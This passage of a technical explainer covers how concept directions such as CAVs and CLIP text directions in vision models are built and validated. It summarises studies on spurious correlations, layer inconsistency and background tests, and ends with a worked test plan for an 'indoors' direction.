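where **a**ᵢ are the activations of the examples and γ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. The weight βᵢ is positive for examples with the concept and negative for those without it. In the example, this can produce a roughly circular boundary around grey. The paper reports that such regions capture the distribution of concepts better than vectors do and give explanations that agree more closely with human annotations. The explanations also stay the same if one rotates the whole activation space.

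Concept gradients, a 2023 method that Wenkmann and Garreau describe briefly, represents a concept with a non-linear function *g*(**a**) instead of a linear score. The gradient of *g* at an activation gives the direction in which the concept increases fastest there. If *g* is the squared distance from grey, the gradient is (2, 0) at red and (0, 2) at blue. Each image can therefore have its own concept direction, which one can still compare with the gradient of a class score, as TCAV does.

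A milder alternative keeps directions but accounts for the fact that CLIP's embeddings lie on a sphere. Adding two vectors of length one usually gives a vector of a different length, so the sum is usually not on the sphere. *Compositionality with Primitives* (2026) describes a method called Geodesically Decomposable Embeddings, which first maps the embeddings to a flat space that touches the sphere at a chosen point. In that space, it finds separate directions for objects and attributes, which can be added and mapped back to the sphere. Sonthalia and colleagues cite work by Davide Berasi and colleagues, who found that CLIP's image embeddings are approximately additive after the mapping to flat space. A small drawback is that the directions depend on the chosen point.

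Regions and non-linear functions cost more:

- They need many examples of the concept, whereas a direction can come from one pair of prompts. One could fit a kernel SVM to sentences, but images are far from all texts in CLIP's space. Every similarity would be small and the score would stay close to *b*, so the classifier would give nearly every image the same answer unless one corrected for the gap first.
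- A region doesn't provide one vector that a researcher can add to an activation, compare with other concepts or carry into another model with a matrix.
- A flexible classifier can learn the concept itself when the activations don't represent it in any simple form. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh restrict their argument to linear readouts for this reason, since a powerful enough readout could memorise the right answer for every combination.

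When a concept looks different in different settings, a separate direction for each setting may be enough. A researcher can subtract the embedding of "two raised fingers" from that of "three raised fingers" for photographs of hands, and "the digit 2" from "the digit 3" for handwriting. This needs no labelled images of either number, but the researcher has to know which setting each image belongs to, and scores from the two directions are not on the same scale.

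## How can a concept direction be tested before it is trusted?

High classification accuracy doesn't show whether a direction represents a concept or something that usually accompanies it. For example, if 90 of 100 horse photographs show grass, and so do 20 of 100 other photographs, a direction that responds only to grass would classify 85% of the 200 photographs correctly as horse or non-horse.

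### Vectors trained without the concept

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how accurate a vector can be without capturing the concept. They used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and 148 kinds of object from Broden, such as cars, dogs and buildings. For each object, they fitted an ordinary CAV to the late-layer activations of 50 images with the object and 50 without, then tested it on 100 of each.

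They also made a deliberately wrong CAV for the same object:

1. Run the ordinary classifier on more images without the object.
2. Collect 50 that it wrongly classifies as containing the object. For cars, these tended to show roads and buildings.
3. Fit a new classifier with these 50 as the positive examples and ordinary images without the object as the negative ones.

The new classifier for "car" was trained without any pictures of cars. On test images with and without the target object, these false-positive CAVs were still 74% accurate on average, compared with 81% for ordinary CAVs. Guessing would give 50%, so the false-positive CAVs kept about three quarters of the ordinary CAVs' advantage over guessing.

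The average cosine between the two vectors was 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary CAV's accuracy comes from spurious correlations. The experiment shows that a vector can classify well without examples of its concept, but it probably overstates how much of an ordinary CAV is spurious. The procedure selects images that score high on the ordinary CAV, which pushes the new vector towards the ordinary one. Some selected images also share real features with the concept. For example, the false positives for "dog" included other animals, which can share features such as fur with dogs.

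### Changing the background

A more direct test is to put the object against an unusual background. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random pictures that didn't contain the concept, and called the accuracy on these images *hard accuracy*.

They also computed a *segmentation score*. The layer's activation is a grid, so each position contributes part of the dot product with the CAV. The score is the share of the positive contributions that falls inside the object's outline.

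| How they computed the CAV | Ordinary accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Pattern-CAV | 80.4% | 53.5% | 14.3% |
| Fitted to object outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Classifier, same weights at every position | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Fitted to outlines, same weights at every position | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |

*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) rescales accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. On that scale, the ordinary classifier fell from 0.66 to 0.10 once the background no longer helped. The vectors fitted to outlines were less accurate on ordinary images, but their accuracy fell much less.

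Some of the drop may instead come from pasted backgrounds looking unnatural, which can shift every image's score past the threshold without changing the ranking. The AUC would show whether this happened. The segmentation scores are also hard to judge without knowing the size of the objects, because contributions spread evenly over the picture would give a score equal to the share of the picture the object fills.

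The third proposed measure, *augmentation robustness*, checks whether the score stays the same after a change that leaves the concept intact, such as flipping the picture or removing its colour. If the change moves the activation by Δ**a**, the measure is

*R* = 1 − mean(|**v** · Δ**a**| / ‖Δ**a**‖)

The ordinary CAVs scored between 0.94 and 0.99 for robustness, but a random vector would score about 0.992 in a space with 10,000 dimensions, because it is almost at right angles to any particular change. A robustness score is therefore useful only for a direction that has already passed a test of whether it detects the concept.

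More training images improved the accuracy of the classifiers but not of the pattern-CAVs. If 99 of 100 horse photographs show grass, the one without grass barely changes an average, but a classifier can adjust its boundary to fit it. Text directions have the same problem in Nguyen and colleagues' simplified model, where a text embedding resembles a difference of means over captioned images, so more captions of the same kind wouldn't remove a correlated feature such as grass.

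### Layers, related concepts and position

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, studied three other ways a CAV can mislead. They created a dataset, Elements, in which each image contains four objects with a known colour, shape and texture. The classes are combinations such as "striped triangles", so an accurate network has to use these concepts, and the researchers know roughly what its TCAV scores should be.

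Adding a fixed concept vector to the activations in one layer usually doesn't have the same effect as adding any fixed vector in a later layer. Many layers set negative numbers to zero. Adding 1 to an input of 2 raises such a layer's output by 1, but adding 1 to −0.5 raises it by only 0.5, and adding 1 to −3 doesn't change it. Nicolson and colleagues prove that the two vectors can match for every activation only if the function between the layers is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats with each step along the concept vector, and a real network is unlikely to have that form.

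A concept's TCAV scores can conflict between layers. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although classifiers detected shapes with over 93% accuracy in both. To measure such conflicts, Nicolson and colleagues counted the layers in which a concept's score was above the chance level. Their consistency score is 1 if all layers are on the same side of that level and 0 if they split evenly. It averaged 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. In 23% of cases for Elements and 14% for the ResNet-50, it was 0.5 or lower, meaning at least a quarter of the layers were on the opposite side from the rest.

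**Related concepts.** They then trained networks on three versions of the data. In the first, every combination of colour and shape was equally common. In the second, only triangles were red, and in the third, all triangles were also red. The cosine similarity between the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" rose with each version, until they were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept.

When only triangles could be red, "red" also got a high TCAV score for "striped triangles", a class that doesn't depend on colour. Nicolson and colleagues think the network is unlikely to have used "red", because it classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly. But a network can use red as extra evidence for a triangle even if it can recognise triangles without it. Showing the network a red striped square would better test whether it uses red.

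If the example pictures have stripes only on the left, the CAV may represent "stripes on the left". One can check this by arranging the CAV in the same grid as the layer and computing the length of its part at each position. Nicolson and colleagues used position-specific CAVs to examine a network that had learned the class "striped triangles on the left". The TCAV score was high for stripes on the left and often no different from chance for stripes on the right, which correctly reflected the network's dependence on position.

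Nicolson and colleagues also applied these checks to a melanoma classifier. With random skin images as the negative set, CAVs for medical concepts were only 50% to 65% accurate. Using images that experts had labelled as lacking the concept raised accuracy to between 60% and 75%. But the CAV for "regular vascular structures" then became more similar to the one for "irregular vascular structures" than to any other, probably because the two shared a negative set. They decided not to interpret either set of scores, although many of the scores were consistent between layers and looked medically sensible.

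### Should the layers agree?

Later work has tried to fix these problems. Erogullari and colleagues make the CAVs of related concepts perpendicular. *GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) combines a concept's CAVs from several layers into one vector, then translates that vector back into a separate CAV for each layer. Because part of the training penalises the variance of TCAV scores between layers, more consistent scores don't show that the combined vector is more accurate.

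Differences between layers can also indicate whether a network uses a concept it encodes. Rane and colleagues compared two skin cancer classifiers, one trained without the microscope artefact and one that had learned to use it. Early layers of both networks encoded the artefact, because it was visible in the test images. The first network filtered it out in its last few layers, while the second retained it through to the prediction. A method that made the layers agree could hide this difference.

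### Four claims that need different tests

"This direction represents indoors" can mean four things.

| Claim | Test | Evidence against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The score tracks the concept | Compute the AUC on labelled images that played no part in choosing the direction | An AUC near 0.5 |
| It doesn't just track a correlate | Repeat the test on images in which the usual correlate is misleading | A much lower AUC |
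| It holds in new contexts | Compute the AUC separately for each context | A good overall result with failures in some contexts |
| The model uses it | Move activations along the direction and measure the output | No more effect than from directions for unrelated concepts |

A direction can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, a direction for "grass" might strongly affect a network's "horse" score, which would show that the network uses grass to compute that score, but not that the direction represents horses.

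The third test computes a separate AUC for each context because baseline scores can differ between contexts, for example between day and night. A direction that passes may still need a different threshold in each context.

Savietto and colleagues provide evidence that detection and use need separate tests. Their colour swaps usually succeeded with directions found by averaging activations. With directions from probes trained to detect the colours, swaps succeeded in only 3.7% of attempts for Qwen and Gemma and in 61.1% for InternVL. The two methods used different training pictures, which may explain part of the difference. A failed intervention is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores a concept, since another direction for the same concept may work.

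The intervention must also change the model's own activation. EZPC's removal tests fall short here because they changed only a score built to imitate CLIP's. The best test uses a network whose behaviour the researcher already knows, such as the chest X-ray network with a planted bias that was used to test TextCAVs.

### Checks that need no labels

**Paraphrased prompts.** One can rebuild the direction from different wordings, such as "inside a building" instead of "indoors", and compare how the resulting directions rank a pool of unlabelled images. If the rankings differ a lot, at least one of the directions is wrong. Similar rankings don't prove that the directions are right, because they may all track the same correlate of the concept instead of the concept itself.

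**Random prompts.** *Waffling around for Performance* (2023) replaced the class descriptions that a language model had written for CLIP with random words or characters. Accuracy across eleven benchmarks was similar or better, so the gain from the original descriptions may not have come from their meaning. The paper used labels to measure accuracy, but the test can be adapted to work without them by replacing "indoors" and "outdoors" with unrelated pairs of words and ranking the images again. If the ranking hardly changes, it doesn't depend on the concept.

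**Edited image pairs** can show whether a direction responds to a correlate of the concept. Darkening a photograph of a kitchen leaves the scene indoors, so its score on an indoor direction should stay roughly the same. Dividing the change in score by the spread of scores in a reference set shows whether the change is large. This works well for simple correlates such as brightness. Editing the concept itself, such as by turning the kitchen into an outdoor scene, is harder, and someone has to check that the edit changed nothing else.

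**Agreement between models.** A direction that ranks images similarly in two models is less likely to reflect a quirk of one of them. But models can share mistakes, especially if they learned from similar captions. Savietto and colleagues found that the similarities between colour vectors were almost the same in their three models, with correlations of at least 0.93, but this doesn't show that the models organise colours correctly. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), a study of language models, similarly warns that its example sentences may reflect how language models express a concept instead of the concept itself, because fourteen such models wrote them.

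### Why someone still has to look at the images

A direction for "indoors" and one for "no visible sky" would classify most photographs the same way. Both could be stable under paraphrasing, differ from random prompts and be similar across models. Unlabelled images can show where the two directions give different results, for example on a photograph of a greenhouse, but someone still has to label the greenhouse as indoors or not.

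Testing a direction still requires labels, even if it was found without them. Fewer are needed, because a few hundred labels can test a direction for a concept that matters, while thousands of other directions are left untested.

The researcher has to look for the right images deliberately, because a random sample may not contain enough of them. If greenhouses and similar cases make up 4% of a collection, 200 random photographs will include about eight. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared ways of correcting networks that rely on spurious correlations. They found that choosing between models or settings was unreliable when there were too few examples of the rare combinations.

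### A worked test for "indoors"

If a CLIP direction for "indoors" is used to sort a photo collection, the concept's likely correlates include furniture, artificial light and the absence of sky or plants. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found hints of such links in their ResNet-50. CAVs for "building" often responded to the upper corners of the picture, perhaps because sky there suggests an outdoor scene. The CAV for "sky" had cosine similarities of about −0.35 with the CAVs for indoor objects such as towels and countertops.

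The researcher picks 20 things that occur both indoors and outdoors, such as dogs, chairs and plants. For each one, they subtract the embedding of a prompt like "a photo of a dog outdoors" from that of "a photo of a dog indoors". They then average the differences and scale the result to length one. Outdoors works as the contrast because nearly every photograph is taken either indoors or outdoors. Subtracting "a garden" from "a room" would be a worse choice, because the direction would also include the difference between furniture and plants.

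The researcher first computes the mean and spread of the score on a reference set of 5,000 unlabelled photographs from the same collection, then runs checks that need no labels. For example, if cropping the sky out of street photographs raises their scores by one standard deviation, the direction probably depends on sky, and the researcher can revise the prompts before labelling any images.

**Hard cases.** They collect 50 photographs for each cell of this table:

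| | Usual surroundings | Misleading surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Indoors | Kitchens, offices | Greenhouses, rooms with large windows |
| Outdoors | Beaches, streets | Café terraces, sofas on a pavement |

The greenhouses and windows are hard positives, and the terraces and sofas are hard negatives. Two people label the photographs without knowing the scores, and the researcher sets aside any photographs they disagree on, such as those of covered markets. The researcher also sets a pass mark in advance, such as an AUC of at least 0.80 in both columns. With 50 positives and 50 negatives, an AUC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.04, which is precise enough to recognise a useless direction but not to choose between two good ones.

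Suppose the AUC is 0.98 for photographs with the usual surroundings and 0.35 for those with misleading ones. Among photographs with misleading surroundings, an outdoor one then outranks an indoor one 65% of the time, so the direction seems to track furniture or the absence of plants. The researcher should reject it as a direction for "indoors", even though it would do well on the collection as a whole. If 4% of the photographs have misleading surroundings, and the direction correctly classifies 35% of those and 98% of the rest, its overall accuracy is about 95%.

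If the direction passes, the researcher repeats the test separately for portraits, pets, product photographs and night scenes. Each group needs both indoor and outdoor examples so that the researcher can check whether the score distinguishes them.

The researcher can test separately whether another network uses "indoors", for example to recognise sofas. They map the direction into that network and move the activations of sofa photographs along it by about the average difference between indoor and outdoor photographs. They then repeat this with steps of the same length along the directions for "furniture" and several unrelated concepts. If "indoors" changes the "sofa" score no more than the unrelated concepts do, the test gives no evidence that the network uses it. If "furniture" has a much larger effect, the effect of "indoors" may come from its overlap with "furniture".

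A researcher who rewrites the prompts after a failed test needs new photographs of hard cases for the next test, because the old ones influenced the choice of direction.
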